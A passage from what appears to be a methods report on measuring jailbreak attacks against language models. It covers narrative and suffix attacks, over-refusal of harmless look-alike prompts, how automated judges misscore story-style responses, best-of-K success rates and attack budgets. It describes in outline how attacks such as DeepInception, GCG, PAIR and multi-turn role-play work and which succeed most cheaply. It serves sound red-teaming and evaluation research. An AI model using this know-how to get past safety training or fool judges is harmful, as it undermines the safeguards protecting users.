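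General tests of usefulness are a poor substitute for harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining it. With either of two existing defences, the models refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the refusal rate rose from 12.2 percent to about 20.6 percent with one defence and 28.3 percent with the other.

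*GuardrailAgent* (2026) had a language model generate harmless role-play prompts, but these are only a partial solution without matching harmful ones. If a model refuses one, the refusal can't be traced to the fictional frame, since no harmful prompt uses the same frame. The prompts also needed the kind of audit that Chouldechova and colleagues gave the harmful ones. In the example given to the generating model as harmless, an admissions officer who is being threatened asks how to identify applicants' race.

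### Separating the story from the rewriting

Even a faithful story is longer than the plain request, uses different words, and may end with instructions on how to answer. Scale AI found that fictional attacks needed more text than direct ones, and that prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters tended to be the most effective, although the average prompt had 290 characters. Its figures don't separate the effect of the fiction from the effect of the length.

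A neutral rewrite, used as a fourth condition alongside the direct request, the story and the suffix, helps to separate them. It is a piece of non-fiction as long as the story, with the same request and closing instructions. For the lemonade request, it could describe the stall's location, equipment and opening hours, with no characters or plot. The table gives invented results for 100 harmful requests and their 100 twins, with one response to each prompt.

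| Condition | Successful attacks | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 |
| Neutral rewrite of equal length | 14 | 3 |
| Narrative | 32 | 12 |
| Direct request with a suffix | 11 | 4 |

The neutral rewrite adds nine points to the direct request's success rate, which is the effect of length, new wording and closing instructions. The narrative adds another 18, the best estimate of the fiction's effect. A report that compared only the direct and narrative conditions would attribute all 27 points to the story, overstating its estimated effect by half. If the neutral rewrite had succeeded less often than the direct request, the same comparison would have understated the story's effect.

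The suffix adds six points to the direct rate. The direct request is the right comparison because the suffix doesn't change its wording, though a random string of the same length would be a useful extra control. The 21-point difference between narrative and suffix shows which attack is more dangerous to this target, but it doesn't measure the effect of fiction because the two prompts also differ in length and wording.

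Among the twins, the target refuses harmless stories more often than harmless non-fiction (12 refusals to 3). Some of its 68 successful defences against the narrative attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse stories.

These estimates are rough. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 23 succeed only as a story, five succeed only as a neutral rewrite, and nine succeed as both. The difference in success rate is 18 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 28. Writing three stories for each request would make the result depend less on any one story, but tripling the number of requests would be more informative, because stories built on the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

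### What to release

When a benchmark publishes its attack prompts, as *JailbreakBench* (2024) does, anyone can check whether a story preserved the original request or whether a request labeled harmful was harmless, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the 160 questions. But attackers can also copy the published prompts, and developers can train on them.

For version 1.0, MLCommons publishes the method, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and each system's overall result. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the attacks from everyone except authorised auditors. Maple and colleagues reason that nobody can take back a published result, so they judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They also withhold each system's results by hazard and by attack category until they can report margins of error, so readers can't see which systems are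 weak against role-play. Outside access so far has included a review of the attack code by a member organisation, which is less independent than a review by someone with no ties to MLCommons.

A partial release is also possible. Scale AI published a set of human-written jailbreaks that span several messages, but removed the models' responses and any jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information. It judged the added risk low because many similar collections were already public. But without the responses, outsiders can't check whether the judges scored them correctly.

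For a narrative benchmark, a reasonable division would be:

| Material | Release | Cost to outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, plain requests without sensitive detail, instructions for the preservation check, and numbers of rejected stories | Public | Little, though developers can train on the requests |
| Harmful stories and suffixes | Approved auditors | Readers must trust that the requests survived |
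| Harmless twins | Approved auditors, with a few separate examples made public | Readers can't check most of the over-refusal results |
| Responses and individual scores | Approved auditors, with totals for each condition made public | Readers can't look for errors by the judge |

Publishing a harmless twin reveals the full story used in the attack, and a reader could put the harmful request back, so the public examples should use stories that appear nowhere in the scored test.

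## Judging whether an attack succeeded

Even with well-made test items, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the judge scores the responses. The same attack can rank first under one judge and last under another.

Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of success. A story about the lemonade stall that never gives the method counts as a success if the model only has to avoid refusing, but not if it has to give instructions that someone could follow. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies seldom include a written definition of success, and that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning without one. Researchers should therefore define success before choosing a judge.

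### Refusal phrases, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for listed refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and records a success if it finds none. The search takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it doesn't check whether the response answers the request. It can also miss a success when a response apologises and then gives the full method.

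A trained classifier is a model fitted to human judgements. People label a set of responses, or say which of two they prefer, and training adjusts the model until its scores match their choices. The model then scores new responses, and the tester counts those above a chosen threshold as successes. A classifier can recognise harmful content however the response begins, but it is less reliable on unfamiliar text. If it was trained on ordinary chatbot answers, those may have included few instructions spoken by a character in a play.

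The other common judge is a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric. The tester gives it the plain request, the target's response and a list of questions. The judge answers each question with a number, and a program combines the numbers into a score.

A widely used rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Its designers found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. They also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, so a model may be willing to help and still give poor help. StrongREJECT therefore scores the quality of the answer as well as the willingness to give it:

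Score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Here r is 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. Subtracting 2 from their sum and dividing by 8 gives a value from 0 to 1. The judge must also set r to 1 if the response contains nothing relevant to the request, or no specific information that would help with it.

If the target's story gives the ingredients and steps for lemonade but leaves out one amount, the judge might set r = 0, s = 4 and c = 3. The score is then (4 + 3 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5.

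A vaguer story with s = 2 and c = 5 would get the same 0.625, because a convincing style can make up for missing detail. The rubric also has the judge choose the higher rating when unsure. Both features could inflate the scores of narrative attacks, which often prompt the target for vivid writing.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much the choice among these judges matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using 50 requests from AdvBench, for 150 cases per attack. Their classifier was trained on pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the rubric, Qwen3-30B followed the StrongREJECT instructions, with a threshold of 0.5.

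The table gives the ASR over the 150 cases, in percent.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting by the target itself | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (narrative) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG (suffix) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
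| AutoDAN (evolutionary search for prompts) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of harmful answers placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

DeepInception puts the request into a science-fiction scenario with several characters. It and GCG, a suffix attack, each have 99 successes when judged by refusal phrases. GCG scores 21 percentage points higher under the classifier, while DeepInception scores nearly 11 points higher under the rubric. A paper that used only one of these judges could therefore have reported a tie or a lead for either attack. The comparison is unusually simple because each attack produced one response per request. Several other attacks produced multiple responses, and some procedure had to choose among them.

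The narrative attack's lead under the rubric is uncertain. It comes from Llama 2 and Qwen3, while on Vicuna the suffix attack was slightly ahead, at 34 percent against 32. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall difference runs from just above zero to about 21 points if the 150 cases are treated as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the same 50 requests appear three times.

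The translation attack shows the largest disagreement. It sends the request in languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request, apparently because the model processed the prompt as a translation task. A translated request contains no refusal phrase, which helps explain the 96.0 percent.

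The classifier made the same mistake, counting 40 of those 50 Vicuna responses as successes, so at least 21 of the 40 must have been bare translations. Under the rubric, the attack did worse than the plain request.

In some cases, however, the rubric judge counted more successes than the other methods. It counted 56 for DeepInception where the classifier counted none. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, it counted all 50 requests as successes, four more than the search for refusal phrases. For those four requests, every response contained a listed phrase, but the rubric judge still rated one as specific and convincing enough.

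Except for the translations, nobody had labelled the responses independently, so the study can't show which judge was right. StrongREJECT's designers validated it with a different model, so their validation doesn't carry over to Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR, so it was partly judging its own work. It gave all 50 chosen responses from the persuasion attack on Vicuna the full score of 1, which may reflect its leniency more than the answers themselves. The only other human check, an informal reading in an experiment on repeated attempts, came closer to the rubric than to the other two judges.

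The researchers also ran the experiment only once, did no significance tests, and gave the attacks different numbers of attempts. They did not fully specify how they selected responses. The results are good evidence that a ranking of attacks can depend on the judge, but weak evidence about which attack is strongest, especially against larger models.

### Why stories and suffixes mislead judges differently

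A story can mislead a judge in either direction. If a response stays in character without giving the requested method, a search for refusal phrases counts it as a success, and a rubric judge may do the same if the scene is convincing. In another response, a character may teach an apprentice the method in dialogue that includes every amount and step. A judge that mistakes this for harmless fiction will wrongly record the attack as a failure.

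Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how style alone affects automated judges. They took 100 model responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell each one as a story. People then labelled the stories without seeing the original labels, and every label matched the original. The content was therefore as harmful as before, and a perfect judge would have flagged 50 percent of the responses in either style, but four automated judges scored the stories differently from the originals.

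| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story | Total flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 → 36 | 22 → 14 | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 → 70 | 10 → 4 | 30 → 17 |
| WildGuard | 2 → 12 | 12 → 6 | 55 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 → 2 | 12 → 18 | 54 → 58 |

Three of the four judges missed more harmful responses when the responses were written as stories, so they would have made a narrative attack look weaker than it was. Llama Guard 3 would have made it look slightly stronger. With only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, changes of a few points could be chance, but HarmBench's 24-point rise in missed responses is too large to be chance. The responses were answers rewritten as stories, and replies to real narrative attacks may be longer and harder to follow.

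It should help to give the judge the plain request, such as "How do I make lemonade?", instead of the story that contained it. The judge then checks the response for the recipe and has less reason to assess the plot. StrongREJECT's instructions work this way. However, a judge that hasn't seen the story may miss a recipe that uses the story's terms, such as "moon dust" for sugar.

Meaningless suffixes may cause a different error. They can confuse the target, which then produces rambling or invented text that contains words from the request and no refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judges may mistake failures for successes more often with these suffixes than with other attacks. They note that the developers of the classifier later used by Nguyen and colleagues had found it flagging responses containing only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker. The developers filtered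 those responses out.

There is little evidence that suffixes in particular cause this error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, measured how well one judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored 0.64 on responses to GCG, its best result for any attack, and 0.48 on responses to a GCG variant whose search uses a judge's scores as feedback. Such a search can find suffixes that exploit that judge's mistakes without making the target more helpful to the attacker, so a different judge should produce the final score.

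### How judge errors change the success rate

A judge's mistakes distort the ASR in a predictable way. Let *a* be the true success rate under the written definition. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

Out of all responses, a share *a* are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × *a* of the total correctly. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, are real failures, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − *a*) by mistake. The two parts together give the ASR that the benchmark will report on average:

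Expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two targets can be equally safe and still get different scores from the same judge. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both targets, and the judge labels 80 percent of each target's responses correctly.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
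| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

Target B looks 14 points worse only because the judge more readily counts its responses as successes. The judge's accuracy is the same for both targets, so reporting it would not reveal the problem. This can happen with real models. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that both their judges often mistook its unusual way of responding safely for harmful compliance. Such responses caused few errors on other models.

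Different error rates can also put two attacks in the wrong order. For example, if a narrative attack truly succeeds on 40 percent of requests and a suffix attack on 30 percent, HarmBench's error rates from the style experiment would produce measured success rates of about 34 percent for the narrative attack and 42 percent for the suffix attack. This assumes that HarmBench's error rates for the original responses also hold for suffix attacks.

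When the error rates are known, a tester can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

Estimated true rate = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 50 percent for Target A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 50 percent for Target B.

The correction works only if the error rates come from the same kind of target and attack as the score being corrected. Applying Target A's rates to Target B's score would give 73 percent, further from the truth than the uncorrected 60. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious because the corrected rate is impossible. For the plain requests in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, the judge's published error rates give about −18 percent.

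The correction is also useless for a judge that is close to guessing. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.50, a one-point change in the measured ASR moves the estimate by 20 points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

Even a reasonable judge's error rates take many human labels to estimate. Suppose a tester estimated them for Target A from 50 real successes and 50 real failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 37 to 63 percent, before counting uncertainty in the ASR itself. The formula also assumes one response per request. Picking the best of several responses gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

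*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that are real. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR ranked last after this correction. The method removes false successes but does not restore missed ones. In the example above, it would give 38 percent for Target A and 45 percent for Target B, so both would be too low and they would still differ.

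### Human labels for each kind of attack

Estimating these error rates requires people to label a sample of responses from each attack family and each target. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend also reporting the judge's performance by attack family and target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* illustrates why a single accuracy figure from another dataset isn't enough. It audits four judges on four open-weight models and five ways of prompting them, including plain requests and GCG, using 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged as few as 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests. In the style experiment, which used a more ordinary mix of responses, the same classifier was right 83 percent of the time before the rewriting.

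The near-chance result comes from a sample in which people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the responses in many tests. The result shows that judges are poor at sorting doubtful cases, not that half of a typical benchmark's verdicts are wrong. The sample also excludes any successes that the first judge missed, so a benchmark's own human-labelled sample should include responses that its judge marked safe.

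Luo and Han chose their judge by comparing four candidates with human labels before the main tests. On the two sets of responses they report, HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 82 and 90 percent of the time, while a judge called ShieldLM agreed 69 and 79 percent of the time. Choosing a judge this way takes little labelling, but agreement pooled over all the attacks can hide low agreement on one of them.

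Human labellers also need a definition of success. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial help with heavy disclaimers as harmful, and ignored whether the information was correct. Other studies count only a complete answer as a success. A response that names the lemonade ingredients but gives half the steps could therefore be a success in one human-labelled dataset and a failure in another, even if every labeller applied their definition correctly.

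### Several judges

Labelling responses by hand is slow, so many studies use a panel of automated judges, which can reduce the effect of any one judge's biases. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) compared single judges with panels and found that a well-chosen panel was much less sensitive to superficial features of a response. However, even the best panel's verdicts were still affected by apologies, which are common in responses to harmful requests.

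Judges on a panel can give a response different scores and still agree on whether the attack succeeded. *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score 112 responses from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance, and used the median. Any two judges gave the same score only 41 to 60 percent of the time, but most of the disagreement was between a flat refusal and a softer one, neither of which counts as a success. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks that the study recorded. For an ASR, the useful figure is how often the judges agree on success or failure, reported separately for each attack, but four jailbreaks are too few to estimate it.

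Judges can also agree and be wrong. For several requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but contradicted the human labels. When three of the four were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too. Such shared errors are a particular concern for stories, because most of the judges in the style experiment changed in the same way, becoming worse at recognising harmful content. Disagreement is a good reason to send a response to a person, but checking only those responses would miss the errors that judges share.

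### Separating the evidence from the story

Another remedy is to remove the story before judging the response. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short units of meaning, such as a single instruction or a disclaimer.
2. It picks out the units that help to answer the original request.
3. Two further checks rate how well the selection answers the request and how much unnecessary material it contains.
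4. The system revises the selection using these ratings, and stops when the quality no longer improves or it reaches a set number of rounds.
5. A final check of the selected evidence decides whether it answers the request completely.

Applying this to the stallholder's lesson should remove the characters and scenery and leave the amounts and steps. If the story contains no method, little will remain, and the judge should record the attack as a failure.

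The researchers tested JailMeter on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to 11 kinds of jailbreak, with the obvious refusals removed. Human labelers judged 73 of them, or 22 percent, to be successes. The last column of the table shows the ASR each judge would have produced, calculated from its error rates.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
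| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| HarmBench's written instructions | 79.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| *JailbreakRadar*'s judge | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |

The first three judges had almost the same accuracy but would have given ASRs of 0, 8 and 34 percent. The Llama Guard judge labeled no responses as successes, yet its accuracy was 77.9 percent because most of the responses were failures. The judge from *JailbreakRadar* counted almost every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. If it did the same in the study by Chu and colleagues, some of the high success rates there include responses that didn't answer the question.

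JailMeter's advantage seems to come partly from extracting the evidence. With only the final check, its accuracy was 87.9 percent. One round of extraction raised this to 90.9 percent, and repeated revisions raised it to 97.3 percent. But Huang and colleagues wrote the definition of success that the human labels followed and designed JailMeter around it. The other judges were built for other definitions. All the responses came from a single model. Because JailMeter requires a complete answer, a response with half of a dangerous procedure counts as a failed attack, which may be too lenient for weapons. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could target the judge.

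StrongREJECT did better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which tested six judges on two datasets, one of them the same JailMeter data. It performed consistently well on both, as did JADES, which breaks the request into smaller criteria and scores each one. Huang and colleagues had run StrongREJECT on GPT-4o mini, so the underlying model may account for some of the difference. To assess a judge's accuracy, readers therefore need to know not only the rubric but also which model applied it, with what threshold, and how its verdicts compared with human labels on similar responses.

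### Withholding results until the judge is ready

When nobody has checked the judge on each kind of attack, the safest choice may be to publish no comparison. Maple and colleagues withheld comparative results for version 0.7 of the MLCommons method because they had not yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. Overall accuracy could hide poor accuracy on some of them, and a system might seem weak against an attack because the judge misread its responses. They made reliability by attack family one of the conditions for the next release.

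MLCommons applied the same caution in version 1.0 when it left content framing and deception unscored, which was better than averaging an unreliable number into the total. A narrative benchmark following this approach would label a sample of story responses for each target before releasing a ranking, and leave out any target on which the judge's errors are too large or too uncertain to correct.

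## Counting attempts and setting a fair baseline

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates aren't comparable if one attacker had a single try at each request and the other had hundreds. Readers often can't tell how many tries per request a published rate is based on. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and omit its calculation from the released code.

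### Single-attempt and best-of-K rates

Suppose a tester has n harmful requests and collects K responses to each. Let s(i, t) be 1 if the judge counts response t to request i as a success, and 0 if it doesn't. The single-attempt rate uses one response to each request:

ASR@1 = [s(1, 1) + s(2, 1) + … + s(n, 1)] ÷ n

The best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of its K responses succeeds. Let m(i) be the largest of s(i, 1), s(i, 2), …, s(i, K), so that m(i) is 1 if request i had at least one success:

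ASR@K = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(n)] ÷ n

Both rates are percentages of requests, not responses. If 60 of 200 requests each produce one success in ten responses, the best-of-10 rate is 30 percent, although only 3 percent of the 2,000 responses succeed.

Extra responses raise the rate even when the attack gets no better. Suppose each response to a request succeeds with probability p, regardless of the earlier ones. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

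Probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1 percent, the probability is about 10 percent for 10 responses, 60 percent for 90 and 98 percent for 392.

This formula doesn't hold for adaptive attacks. An attack such as PAIR bases each prompt on the last reply, so p changes from one attempt to the next. It may rise as the prompts improve, or stay near zero if the search keeps refining an approach that doesn't work.

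The formula also fails when repeated tries produce nearly the same response. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, a model gives much the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt gains the attacker almost nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of tries. The typical result in its main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.

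Even when attempts are independent, the formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose two models have a single-attempt success rate of 10 percent. Model A complies with every request 10 percent of the time, while model B always complies with ten of 100 requests and never with the other 90. With ten attempts per request, model A's expected rate rises to 65 percent and model B's stays at 10 percent. Real models fall somewhere between the two, so applying the formula to an average success rate usually overestimates the result.

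### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison in which some methods got far more tries than others. Generation Exploitation, a method from 2023, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers tried 49 settings on Llama 2 13B and took eight responses at each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it succeeded.

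The method scored 89 percent, against 31 percent for GCG. But the 89 percent measures how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG got only one response per request, using the suffix from the last of 500 search steps. The two figures therefore can't show which method is more effective. The reanalysis suggests that a closer match would give GCG 392 responses too, using 392 of the suffixes produced during its search.

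The researchers also reran the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The single-attempt rate on the same model stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and 49 tries can be enough for one to succeed. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from asking many times with some randomness, rather than from settings that weaken the model's refusals.

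### Asking the plain request again

If repeated asking accounts for so much of a jailbreak's success, a fair test must also repeat the question without the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this test on the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar*, in which Chu and colleagues had given each of 17 attacks about 50 tries per question but had asked each plain question only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain questions scored 31 percent with one try, and the best attack, LAA, scored 88 percent. With 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, the plain questions scored 83 percent. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60 percent.

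The two studies used different judges, though the researchers expected them to agree on most responses. The many harmless questions in the set also make the baseline look strong. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high and can produce rambling responses, which give the judge more chances to err.

A test by Nguyen and colleagues avoids two of these problems. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 plainly harmful AdvBench requests, unchanged, 100 times each, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100 percent when judged by the search for refusal phrases, 80 percent by the trained classifier and 50 percent by the rubric.

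Some of the replies counted in the 100 percent figure were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. After reading the replies informally, the researchers put the true rate at about 42 percent.

In the main benchmark, no attack on this model scored above 30 percent under the rubric. DeepInception, the science-fiction scenario, reached that figure with one response per request. Plain requests reached 50 percent, but with 100 responses per request, so comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that the story made the model safer.

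Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that the jailbreak beats K tries of the plain request. They also suggest a harder comparison, the method from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which makes a new random change to the prompt before each try. This gives the attacker varied prompts without a story or search.

### Two attacks that changed places

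Nguyen and colleagues also changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, using the rubric judge and the same 50 requests. The attacks were DeepInception and one in which the target model itself repeatedly rewrites the request to make it look harmless.

| Attack | Original budget | Success | Changed budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses to the same prompt | 66% |
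| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds each | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

With both attacks limited to five candidate responses per request, the rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The shared limit makes the second comparison fairer than the first, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because cutting the rewriting attack to one search also removed four of its five starting points. Each round of a search builds on the one before, so an unlucky start can spoil the whole search.

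DeepInception's new score also shows that the simple formula can be far from the data. If every request had a 32 percent chance of success per try, five tries should succeed on about 85 percent of requests, but the observed rate was 66 percent. This suggests that some requests are much harder than others, although 50 requests are too few to be sure.

### What counts as one attempt

For a reusable story template, one attempt is naturally one filled-in template and one reply. Once the tester has sent every template in a collection, more attempts add nothing unless the target's replies vary. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight DeepInception templates against five models at a temperature of zero. With all eight, the attack succeeded on 24.1 percent of HarmBench requests on average. The tests allowed other attacks 100 tries, but DeepInception had no new prompts after the eighth.

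A collection of templates can also produce two different scores. Suppose two templates each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, with no overlap. Scoring only the best template gives 30 percent, while counting a success with either one gives 60 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both calculations. If the tester picks the best of many templates using the same requests that produce the final score, some of its lead will be luck, and testing it on new requests would give a fairer figure.

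When an attacker writes a new story for each request, every story sent to the target is one attempt. Discarded drafts don't reach the target, but they still take work, so counting only attempts can leave out much of the work. ReNeLLM, for example, is an attack that rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. It checks each rewrite before sending it and tries again if the rewrite fails. In the HarmBench tests by He and colleagues, it needed an average of only 3.9 responses from the target per request. In another test, with at most 20 responses per request, it called the model that writes the prompts 18.7 times on average. The researchers therefore record calls to the target and to the attacking model separately.

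Attempts are hardest to count in suffix searches. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidate suffixes per step, then generated one response with the final suffix. That is one attempt if the unit is a response, 250 if it is a search step, and 128,000 if it is a candidate suffix. The right unit depends on where the search runs. An attacker who searches on their own copy of a model and pastes the result into a commercial chatbot uses a lot of computing power but sends the chatbot only one message, so its developer has only one chance to notice the attack.

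In a role-play spread over several messages, the early messages may only set up the characters, so five messages in one conversation are not five separate tries at the harmful request. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) counts a conversation of up to five turns as one attempt and allows the single-message attacks in its comparison roughly the same number of target responses.

Multi-turn attacks also differ in how often the attacker can retry a message or start a new conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five such attacks with two budgets. The larger followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8 percent with the larger budget to 30.8 percent with the smaller. ActorBreaker normally abandons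 a failing conversation and builds another around a different actor, which the smaller budget prevented. The success rate of Crescendo, which leads the conversation gradually towards the harmful request, rose from 74.2 to 79.3 percent. The smaller budget can't have helped it, so the rise probably reflects chance or another difference between the set-ups. A benchmark of multi-turn role-play should state how many conversations the attacker may start, how long each can be, and whether a refused message can be taken back and reworded.

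### Equal responses, unequal effort

The number of responses is the easiest budget to check because testers can count them on any model, including commercial ones whose size is secret. Responses are also limited in practice, since providers restrict how fast a customer can send messages and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. He and colleagues count every response the target generates, including refusals, replies from warm-up rounds and each reply in a batch. Without such rules, a tester could use dozens of uncounted responses to prepare an attack and then report that it succeeded on the first counted attempt.

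But attacks with the same number of responses can need very different amounts of work, as a story template and a GCG suffix show when each gets one response from the target:

| Unit | Story template copied from a website | Suffix found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | One | One |
| Tokens sent to the target | Many, if the story is long | Few beyond the request itself |
| Computation | One reply | Thousands of candidate suffixes, then one reply |
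| Money | The price of one reply | Mostly the cost of running graphics processors |
| Human time | Minutes to copy, perhaps hours for whoever wrote it | Technical work to set up, then little per request |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and commercial providers usually charge by the token. When *Jailbreak Foundry* plotted success against the average number of tokens per query, PAIR had one of the highest success rates but also one of the highest token counts. ReNeLLM and two other attacks had competitive success rates with far fewer tokens, a difference that a count of responses would not show.

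Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured computation instead. They compared PAIR's rewriting, GCG's suffix search and a set of fixed disguises that includes role-play, with up to ten steps for each. Their main measure is the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, needed to reach a 50 percent success rate. The figures below are for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench.

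| Attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps on the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including role-play | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |

GCG needed about 20 times as much computation on the larger model as on the smaller one, while the fixed disguises needed less than three times as much. Each GCG step runs 128 candidate suffixes through the target, so the computation grows quickly with the target's size. Someone comparing only the success rates on the larger model would see a 21-point gap between fixed disguises and GCG but miss the roughly 18-fold difference in computation.

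The compute totals should be treated with caution because they don't match the paper's formula. The formula includes the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens per response. Judging one response should therefore take about 30 trillion operations, which is more than the total reported for the fixed disguises on either model. The ordering is plausible, since a GCG step takes far more computation than filling in a template, but the exact ratios may be wrong.

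Computation is also a poor measure of attacks that people share. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation. It argues that this matters little because developers are likely to block published prompts. That argument is weaker for narrative attacks, since a person can reword a blocked story with almost no computation.

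Money can combine several of these costs, which is why FAR.AI's leaderboard uses it. But a dollar figure depends on current prices and usually leaves out unpaid human work, which can be the main expense. *M2S* (2025) contrasts multi-turn jailbreaks by people, which succeeded on over 70 percent of HarmBench requests, with automated single-message attacks, which had single-digit success rates against strong defences. The human attacks took much skilled labour and time. For narrative attacks, a benchmark could record how long the writers spent on each story and whether they saw the target's replies while writing.

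### How much 50 requests can show

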